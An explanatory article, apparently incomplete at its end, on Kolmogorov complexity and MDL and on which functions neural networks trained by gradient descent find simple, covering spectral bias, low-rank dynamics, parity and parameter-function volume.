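# Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity biases of gradient descent

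## What do Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity of neural networks measure?

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. An object is simple if that program is short, and random if the program is about as long as the object itself. When many functions would fit a neural network's training data equally well, training tends to find a fairly simple one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. "Simple" may not mean the same thing in both cases, which matters to anyone who hopes that a network trained on observations will find the process that produced them.

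### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. They came to it from different problems, according to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*: Solomonoff from induction, Kolmogorov from information, Chaitin from randomness. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. For a string of bits x,

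K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits each. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and a code that exploits the imbalance compresses it to roughly 7,200 bits. A string can also have a short program without any visible pattern. The digits of π seem as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program generates any number of them.

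Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by that much. For example, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a random string is below one in a million.

For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*). Inputs and outputs need finite descriptions, so measured quantities must be given to a stated precision. Running time doesn't affect K(f), so a program that takes a billion years counts the same as one of equal length that finishes at once. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the measure therefore assumes an observer with unlimited computing power,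 which no trained network has.

### The choice of computer

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's K on U is within c bits of its K on V. This is because a program for V can run on U with an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the string, so it adds a constant number of bits.

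*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that complexities measured with different reasonable description languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but it is larger than the entire length of a 30-bit string.

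How much two computers disagree about a string's complexity also depends on whether the string or the computers are chosen first. For two fixed computers, the disagreement per bit shrinks to zero as the string grows. But if the computers are chosen after the string, the difference "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction*. *LT^2C^2* (2013) gives the trivial case, in which some machine assigns the given string the lowest possible complexity. Comparisons of K are therefore safe for large objects and for growing families of objects, but the claim that one physical law is a dozen bits simpler than another is meaningless unless the language is specified.

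### Why nobody can compute it

Consider "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". Bédard counts nineteen syllables in that phrase, so it describes the number it declares indescribable. This is Berry's paradox, and a version of it rules out any program that computes K. Suppose such a program existed. A few extra lines could then search through all strings in order, stop at the first with complexity above a million bits, and print it. But the searching program is itself a description of that string, and it is shorter than a million bits. (If the routine for K is too long for this to work, a larger number than a million restores the contradiction.)

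The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. Experiments on networks and Kolmogorov complexity therefore measure a computable proxy, and the choice of proxy can affect the result.

The usual one comes from the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. It replaces the general-purpose programming language with a restricted code in which shortest descriptions are computable. In its oldest form, the two-part code, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

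L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data once the hypothesis is known. Shaw and colleagues tell it as a story about a sender and a receiver. Alice and Bob both hold the inputs, say a pile of photographs, and Alice must send Bob the yes-or-no label of each. She may send a rule first and then only what Bob needs to correct the rule's mistakes. If the rule is right 90% of the time, an efficient code spends about 0.15 bits on each label it predicts correctly (−log₂ 0.9) and 3.32 bits on each it gets wrong (−log₂ 0.1).

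| What Alice sends | Bits for the rule | Total for 100 labels | Total for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label, no rule | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A crude rule, right 90% of the time | 20 | 67 | 489 |
| A detailed rule, right 99% of the time | 200 | 208 | 281 |

The crude rule gives the shorter total description with 100 labels, but the detailed rule does with 1,000, and the crossover comes at about 464. So the simplest account of the same phenomenon depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) builds its theory of simplicity bias on this point.

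For a network, the rule is a long list of numbers, which Alice has to round before sending. Yang and colleagues note that the precision she chooses shifts the balance between the two parts.

### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed curve that is not a straight line. A common choice, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without activation functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Even a small network, with 30 inputs and one layer of 300 units, has more than 9,000 weights.

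Gradient descent is the usual way to set a neural network's weights. It starts from random weights. At each step, it measures the error on the training data, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error most. The stochastic version, SGD, estimates the error from a small random batch of examples at each step.

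The smallest possible case is a network with one weight w that outputs wx and is trained to compute y = 2x. At x = 1, the squared error is (w − 2)², and its slope is 2(w − 2). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.976. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after twenty steps w is about 1.98.

Gradient descent does not use program length. Each step depends on the slope of the error at the current weights, and a short description of the target helps only if it affects those slopes. The natural measure of simplicity for neural networks is therefore ease of learning. A function is easy to learn if gradient descent reaches low error on unseen inputs within a practical number of steps and examples. Ease depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the distribution of inputs. No invariance theorem limits how much training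 speed can differ between two designs that can express the same solution, and *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that the difference can be vast.

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a link between the two measures for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. As K(f) grows, the smallest total weight size with which such a network can compute f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f), up to a fixed scale. But this result concerns the smallest weights that can compute f, and gradient descent may not find them. Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand, but standard training from random weights failed to find anything like it.

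### Four cases

The two measures come apart in both directions.

| | Easy for gradient descent | Hard for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| **Short program** | y = 2x | Parity of 30 bits |
| **Long program** | A linear function of 1,000 inputs with random coefficients | Random labels |

The parity function outputs whether the number of ones among chosen input bits is odd or even. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a version in which the bits that count are chosen at random and the network sees only inputs and answers. For a 30-bit input, a program for the function needs a line or two of code plus 30 bits to mark which bits count. Their network had one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, which is enough to represent any such parity exactly. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the input grew, and at around 30 bits training did no better than guessing in any reasonable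 time. Training fails because the gradient is almost the same whichever bits count. This failure depends on the choice of bits being hidden. If all the bits count and the designer knows it, a suitable network can learn parity.

The linear function is the reverse of parity, with high Kolmogorov complexity but an easy training problem. Its 1,000 random coefficients take 16,000 bits to list at 16 bits each, and by the counting argument that list almost certainly can't be shortened much. The few hundred bits of slack in Kolmogorov complexity are far too few to close the gap with parity. Yet the squared error is shaped like a single bowl, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point. If the inputs vary independently and on the same scale, all thousand weights move towards their coefficients at once, each just as the lone weight moved towards 2. Training does need at least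 about a thousand examples, and strongly correlated inputs slow it down.

Networks can fit random labels. In the experiments of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), SGD with unchanged settings drove the training error on randomly labelled images to zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, convergence slowed as the share of random labels rose. A full set of random labels for those pictures holds about 166,000 bits, which the network in effect memorises. Its error on new pictures stays high because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses, there is nothing to learn, which makes this case hard for every conceivable learner. Parity does have a rule to find, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the gradient-based method, since no choice of network removes it.

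### Causal mechanisms

A causal mechanism is the process that produces an effect from its causes. It is written P(effect | causes), the probability of each outcome given the values of the causes. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) also equivalently describes the effect as a function of its causes and noise, which covers every unmeasured influence.

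Some researchers expect causal descriptions to be the shortest. The joint distribution of a cause and its effect can be split into P(cause) and P(effect | cause), or into P(effect) and P(cause | effect). Both splits are mathematically correct, but Janzing and Schölkopf argue that the first typically gives simpler pieces. In their example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve whose centre shifts with X. The causal description needs a fair coin and a bell curve with three constants for its base position, shift size and width. In the backward description, P(Y) is a two-humped curve that already needs all three constants, and P(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depend on the same three. At 16 bits per number, the causal description uses 48 bits for constants, while the backward one uses 80 if each piece is described separately.

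This repetition is a clue to the causal direction. If nature sets the cause and the mechanism separately, neither should contain information about the other. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) accordingly assumes that the shortest description of the whole consists of separate descriptions of its causal parts. Under this assumption, one can infer the causal direction by choosing the one with the lower Kolmogorov complexity. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) uses MDL instead.

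This is an assumption about the world, and it does not follow from the definitions alone. Grünwald says explicitly that MDL involves no belief that simpler models are more likely to be true. He defends preferring them as a strategy that can work even when the world is not simple. The assumption also compares only two directions between the same variables, so a causal mechanism can have a shorter description than its reverse and still be long, or longer than a shortcut that predicts well without being causal. Marty and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell water birds from land birds. The bird's body is the reliable, causal feature, but water in the background has a shorter description and usually gives the right answer. The background corresponds to Alice's crude rule and the body to her detailed one.

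The definitions don't assign mechanisms to a cell either. Grünwald points out that a table of drop heights and fall times compresses to the coefficients of one second-degree polynomial plus small deviations, so this mechanism seems to belong with y = 2x. Encryption is just as causal, since the plain text and the key together produce the coded text, and the program that does it is short. But Janzing and Schölkopf note that cryptographers believe that, for good ciphers, no efficient method can detect the link between plain and coded text without the key. A trait to which a thousand genes each added their own small amount would belong with the long linear function. At least three of the four cells therefore contain mechanisms, but it is an open question which cells hold most of the mechanisms that scientists look for.

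## Which functions do networks trained by gradient descent find simple?

Gradient descent removes some parts of a network's error much sooner than others. When many functions fit the training data, this order influences which one the network learns. Researchers have described the order in terms of frequency, rank, agreement with a linear rule, the statistics of the inputs, and the number of input bits that interact. Most of these findings predate 2025, and later work has revised several.

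### Low frequencies

A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes. By 2019, two groups had reported at about the same time that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target first (*Spectral methods*, 2026). One group called this the F-principle, but it is now usually called spectral bias. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* by training a network on the sum of two sine waves, with frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data but took about 22,000 to fit the whole function.

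The explanation comes from the arithmetic of a single training step. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, set it out for very wide networks trained with very small steps. Let e be the list of errors on the n training examples, each the network's output minus the target. A weight change that corrects one example also shifts the outputs on the others. An n × n table K, the neural tangent kernel, records these side effects: its entry for examples i and j measures how far a correction to one moves the output on the other. With step size η, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

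e(t + 1) = e(t) − ηK e(t).

Some patterns of error across the examples have a special property: K multiplies the whole pattern by a single number. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of K, and the number is its eigenvalue λ. Each step multiplies an error with this pattern by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt).

Any error is a sum of these patterns, and each one shrinks at its own rate. Cutting a pattern to 1% of its starting size takes ln 100 / (ηλ) steps. At η = 0.1, that is about 46 steps for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 4,605 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.01. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training shrinks each pattern at a separate rate. The formula requires K to stay constant during training, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks.

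Frequency enters the formula through K. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine waves, and Basri and colleagues calculated that the eigenvalues of a shallow ReLU network fall as 1/k² for frequency k. Doubling the frequency should therefore quadruple the training time. When they trained networks on one frequency at a time, the time to reach 5% error grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, even with ten hidden layers. Under this law, frequency 14 should take only about twelve times as long to learn as frequency 4, so the two-wave demonstration illustrates the order of learning better than the rate.

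A small change in design can even reverse the order. Basri and colleagues showed that without bias terms, the constants added to each unit's sum, the same shallow network can learn a wave of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3.

How the inputs are presented also matters. Tancik and colleagues trained networks to output the colour at each position in a picture, and the results were blurry. When they first passed the positions through a set of sines and cosines, the networks reproduced fine detail. A short program computes those sines and cosines, so the change hardly affects the Kolmogorov complexity of the picture, but it lets the network learn some components that training would otherwise practically never reach. In a test with 32 training points, the training error kept falling as they put more weight on high frequencies, but the error on new points was lowest at an intermediate weight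 and rose beyond that.

More recent work treats learning low frequencies first as a special case. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes input features that make a model learn frequencies near a chosen value before lower ones. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, studied the Poisson equation, which can turn the load along a stretched string into the string's shape. Loads and shapes are both sums of sine waves. They proved that a single-matrix model learns each wave at a speed that depends only on how much that wave varies across the training loads. In their smooth loads, the variance of wave k falls as 1/k⁴, so the model learns the tenth wave 10,000 times more slowly than the first. When all waves have equal variance, it learns them at the same rate.

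Ainslie and colleagues got a different result with ordinary nonlinear networks, where the remaining error was about the same size at almost every frequency. The true shapes have very little high-frequency content, so the error at high frequencies was large relative to the target. On a plot of relative error, this looks like spectral bias, even though the networks had not learned the high frequencies more slowly. A relative-error plot made at the end of training is therefore weak evidence about the order of learning.

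### Low rank

A linear map from inputs to outputs is a sum of modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a certain strength, and the number of modes is the map's rank. A general map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs takes 10,000 numbers to write down, but a map of rank one takes 200. A bias towards low rank is therefore a bias towards shorter descriptions, at least when the description is a list of numbers.

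The clearest case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. It can compute only linear maps, but its layers change how training proceeds. Saxe and colleagues solved the two-layer case in 2014, and Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate the solution. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the two layers start out small and aligned with the modes. If a mode has strength s in the data and θ in the network, then in suitable units of time

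dθ/dt = θ(s − θ).

The factor θ appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so a mode near zero in both layers hardly grows at first. If two modes have strengths 10 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches 99% of its final size at about t = 1.4, when the weak one has reached only 0.4% of its own. The weak mode reaches 99% at about t = 11.5. For much of the time in between, the network in effect computes a rank-one map. A single-layer network has no factor θ, so both modes approach their targets at the same rate.

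This order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that all its modes have equal strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) found that a simplified Muon learns all modes at the same time and finishes the weak ones first.

They then tested how losing this order affects generalization. Their network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through one shared layer, and every pairing of input and output used the same underlying mapping from four numbers to four vectors. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. In this experiment, the low-rank bias of ordinary SGD led the network to the common mapping. The shared layer had a rank of about four, the true dimension of the task, and the network was right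 on pairings it had never seen. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well, but it gave the shared layer a much higher rank, and the network failed on the remaining pairings.

SGD's simplicity bias can also lead it away from the intended rule. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added to each picture of a handwritten digit a single pixel whose position gave away the answer. When the pixel was dim, SGD relied mainly on the digit and did better than Muon on pictures without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better. Brightening the pixel hardly changes the length of the rule "read the answer from the lit pixel", so in this experiment a feature's simplicity for SGD depended on how strong the feature was in the data.

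With Muon, noise from small batches of data can restore the order. Jacobs and Burkholz derived this for deep linear networks and found lower effective rank with smaller batches in image and language models. The effect was consistent but tiny in the language model, which had 162 million weights. Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed step size raised its total effective rank by 0.6%.

### Linear rules and simple statistics first

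Early in training, a linear classifier can account for most of what a nonlinear network gets right. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much information a network's predictions give about the correct labels once a linear classifier's predictions are known. If they give none, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

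In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 pictures from the last five. By the time the network matched the best linear classifier, a linear rule explained 80% of the information in its answers. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The network kept this linear part even when trained until it fitted every example. They warn that the network need not be nearly linear at this stage, because its boundary between the classes may be very complicated and still agree with a linear rule on most pictures.

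Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the data rather than the function. They built imitations of CIFAR-10, trained the same network on each, and tested it on real images. The crudest imitation kept only the average of each class and the correlations between pairs of pixels, so its images were coloured noise. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on this noise was as accurate as one trained on real images. With two better imitations, which captured more complicated statistics, the accuracies matched for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Networks already trained on another large set of images went through the same progression.

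The two accounts of early training are related but distinct, because a model can come to use more complicated statistics while its function stays linear. Refinetti and colleagues found this in a simpler model, a single unit whose boundary between two classes is always a straight line. Training first placed the line using only the class averages, then used the correlations as well, and finally used higher-order statistics.

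Later work has looked for a common cause in saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists as a proposed mechanism across architectures. In these dynamics, training slows near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero, and the network learns a new feature each time it escapes one. The slow start of a weak mode in the deep linear network is the simplest example.

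### Few interacting bits

For Boolean functions, which map bits to a yes or no, degree is the counterpart of frequency. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. The majority vote of three bits is ½(a + b + c − abc), and their parity is the single product abc, so both have degree three. Parity has no one-bit terms, but most of the majority function's weight is in them, and their sum alone has the right sign on every input.

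Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that typical networks prefer low-degree terms when fitting training data, and that this preference explains how they generalise (as reported in *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024).

A related measure, sensitivity, is the number of input bits that would each change a function's output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is 3 for the parity of three bits and 1.5 for their majority. Bhattamishra and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, favour low-sensitivity functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a follow-up from the same year, in which the bias was strong enough that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn.

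### The optimiser's share and the architecture's

In the formula exp(−ηλt), the architecture and the data determine the eigenvalues, and the optimiser determines how each eigenvalue affects the speed of learning. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show this with a method that also uses the curvature of the error. The method replaces λ in the formula with λ / (λ + μ), where the user picks the constant μ. With μ = 0.01, the two patterns that took 46 and 4,605 steps would take about 47 and 92. This removes much of the spectral bias without changing the network or the data. In their tests on handwritten digits, however, the faster method ended with lower accuracy on new pictures than ordinary optimisers did.

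To isolate the effect of architecture, Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights. They computed each network's outputs on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs and treated the result as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials that make it up, and its compressibility. Nearly every ReLU network produced a simple picture, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size.

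Residual connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, lowered complexity, while multiplying signals together raised it. Layer width made no difference.

These differences carried over to trained networks. In one test, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum modulo M was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training examples for M = 10, 7 and 4, but succeeded on new inputs only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once Teney and colleagues had tuned the scale of the signals entering each activation. The starting weights alone do not explain this, because an architecture with a simplicity bias still did not produce a complex solution when training began from weights that already computed a complex function.

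*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) ranks the activations differently, arguing that the kinks in ReLU weaken spectral bias because they let a network represent functions that are not smooth. Both rankings may hold in different conditions, since the complexity of tanh networks depends heavily on the size of their weights. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity, learn their activation curves. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), their eigenvalues are more even and they learn high frequencies more easily, but their training can be less stable.

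Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then searched for the best activation function for each task. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, with straight lines between them. An inner loop trained a network with this function, and an outer loop adjusted those values to improve accuracy on held-out data.

| Task | Result with learned activations |
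|---|---|
| Classifying images | Little gain; starting from ReLU, the search found a smooth version of it |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear gains, with more complex functions |
| 16 datasets in table form | Closed the gap to decision trees |
| Modular addition | Learned about ten times faster than with ReLU |

ReLU's bias therefore suits image classification but can be a handicap elsewhere. The comparison favours the learned activation functions, because the outer loop that learns them passes information about the task into the network's design. But an activation function need not be tailored to a single task to beat ReLU. One learned on 22 algorithmic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, against 19.9% for ReLU.

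In another of their experiments, both architecture and training affected which features the networks used. Each training image combined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 picture, and either one was enough to give the answer. ReLU networks used the digit and did no better than chance when only the picture was informative. An activation function tuned for the pictures made the networks rely more on the pictures, but after enough further training they again relied mainly on the digits. Teney and colleagues therefore accept that training dynamics also matter, although they attribute the simplicity bias itself to the architecture.

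### Simple by which measure?

In the 2024 experiments, frequency, polynomial order and compressibility agreed closely across functions that random networks produce. This doesn't establish that they all track one underlying simplicity, because the functions people want networks to learn need not be of that kind. Measures of simplicity can conflict, as rank and frequency do for two functions of x and y treated as large tables of values. The function cos(20x) · cos(20y) has rank one but a high frequency, so it is simpler by rank than cos(x − y), which has a low frequency but rank two because it equals cos x · cos y + sin x · sin y. By frequency, the order is reversed.

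Boolean functions can disagree more sharply. Compare the majority vote of 101 random bits with the parity of just two of them.

| Measure | Majority of 101 bits | Parity of 2 of the 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 75% |
| Degree | 101 | 2 |
| Average sensitivity | about 8 | 2 |

Majority is simpler if simple means linear, but the parity is simpler if it means low degree or low sensitivity. Ordinary training from random weights should favour majority, because each bit alone agrees with the answer about 54% of the time, which provides a useful gradient from the start. For the parity, each bit alone agrees exactly half the time, so single bits give no information about which of the 5,050 possible pairs determines the answer. The two functions have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, since each takes about a line of code and naming the pair adds only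 roughly 12 bits to the parity.

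## Is the networks' preference a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity?

Most of the functions that fit a network's training examples fail on new inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that networks generalise anyway because random weights are much more likely to produce functions with short descriptions. If those descriptions are short in Kolmogorov's sense, the networks' preference is largely a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity.

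### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights computes one function, and many settings compute the same function. P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. Researchers also call it the function's volume, because it is the share of all weight settings that compute f.

A coding argument links volume to program length. Suppose the weights have finite precision. A program that contains a description of the network can run through all the settings, tally which function each one computes, and give the commoner functions shorter codewords, as Morse code does for letters. A good code gives f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The description of the network followed by the codeword is then a program for f, so

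K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c covers the description of the network and of the random draw. If one setting in a million computes f, then f has a program only about 20 bits longer than c. Turned round, the inequality becomes P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)), so a function that needs a long program cannot have a large volume.

Because K is uncomputable, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a practical version:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b).

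Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The network must have a short description and many more weight settings than functions. It also must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, because a computable measure would assign them high complexity even though their K is low.

The theorem gives little support for a match in small networks. A function of seven bits is a table of 128 answers, and a program can contain the table, so K(f) is never much above 128 bits. A program that builds a network and tries out its weights is probably longer than that, and if so, the inequality holds whatever P(f) is. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the proof covers only the true K and only sufficiently complex functions. They add that the bound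 does not explain why networks are biased at all, since it also holds if every function has the same volume. The evidence for a match therefore has to come from experiments.

### Seven-bit functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often the network produced each function.

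The main stand-in for K was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method for compressing files. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest piece that has not occurred before. The score for a string of n bits is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading it forwards and backwards. Here the string is the function's 128 outputs, listed with the inputs in numerical order, so log₂ n is 7. The string 0101… splits into 0, 1 and a remainder that only repeats what came before, so it scores 3 × 7 = 21. A constant string scores 7 by definition.

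The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about 1% of the time. If all functions had equal volumes, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Every high-probability function had a low Lempel–Ziv score. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. Volume also fell as other complexity measures rose, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

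This result concerns untrained networks, so the researchers also checked whether training finds functions in proportion to their volumes. They trained the network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs and recorded how often it arrived at each function that fit. These frequencies closely matched a calculation based on volume, with some scatter, but the match was much worse when the calculation assumed smaller random weights. A second weakness is that plain SGD could not fit the examples perfectly, so they used the common optimiser Adam and a version of SGD that revisits the examples the network gets wrong.

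### Ordered and chaotic networks

In ReLU networks the bias barely changes with the size of the random weights, which makes it hard to show that the bias is why they generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore switched to tanh activations, where the size of the weights matters a lot. Their ten-layer network was in an ordered regime when the weights had a standard deviation σ of 1. Larger values of σ push such a network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

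They trained an ordered network (σ = 1) and a chaotic one (σ = 8) on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested both on the other 64. On simple targets, the ordered network did much better than the chaotic one. The ordered network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic one learned a function more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

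The chaotic network failed even though it was still heavily biased, with the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. It failed because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability P(f) of a single function with complexity K falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with that complexity varies as 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. At α = 0.9, a level 100 bits higher is about a thousand times more likely. The distribution over levels was nearly flat in the ordered network, while complex functions dominated in the chaotic network.

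Mingard and colleagues then used these distributions to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is about 1 in 850 for ε = 10% and m = 64. Their prediction for the complexity of the learned function was

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))ᵐ,

where ε(K) comes from the most accurate functions at each level. For three targets and several sizes of training set, this captured the main trends in networks trained by the modified SGD, in both regimes. Since it contains nothing about gradients, volume seems to determine much of what training finds at this scale. Networks that classified images also generalised worse when larger starting weights or more layers pushed them further into the chaotic regime.

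The experiment is weaker evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, because σ changes several kinds of simplicity at once. Teney and colleagues found that larger weights in tanh networks also raise the function's frequency. A chaotic network loses its preferences for both smooth functions and compressible ones, so its poor results do not show which preference had been useful.

### Functions that mostly give one answer

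A simpler preference, for functions with low entropy, could explain part of the pattern. A function that answers "no" to nearly every input has low entropy, meaning that its answers are very unevenly divided. Its table compresses well because one can list only the exceptions. A network that merely favoured uneven functions would therefore appear to favour short descriptions.

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the simplest network has this preference. Take a single unit that answers 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is positive, with no added constant, and draw its weights from a distribution symmetric around zero. The number of inputs that it maps to 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four choices of sign give these results:

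| Weights | Sums for inputs 10, 01 and 11 | Inputs mapped to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| −1, +2 | −1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| +1, −2 | 1, −2, −1 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

Each count occurs exactly once, and the same happens for any number of inputs. With seven inputs, the function that is always 0 has a probability of 1/128 by itself. The seven functions the unit can compute with a single 1 in their tables have a combined probability of 1/128, and so do the far more numerous functions with 64 ones. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, the preference for uneven functions grows stronger with each added ReLU layer.

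But entropy cannot be the whole explanation. Among functions with the same number of ones, they still found a bias that in some cases clearly favoured low Lempel–Ziv scores, though it was weaker for one distribution of weights than for another. When Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros, networks still generalised better on the simpler targets.

Even this remaining bias need not be toward short programs. A typical simple and balanced function is 0101…, which returns the last input bit. It is also linear and depends on only one of its seven inputs, so the bias could instead be toward linear rules or rules that use few inputs.

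### Parity and the Lempel–Ziv score

Parity is a better test, because it has a short program but is not uneven, linear, or insensitive to its inputs. With the inputs in numerical order, its outputs form the start of the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…. This sequence starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped. The Lempel–Ziv method cuts the first 128 terms into 13 words, so parity scores 91.

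| Function of 7 bits | Program | Lempel–Ziv score | Entropy | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | One line | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Last input bit | One line | 21 | 1 | 1 |
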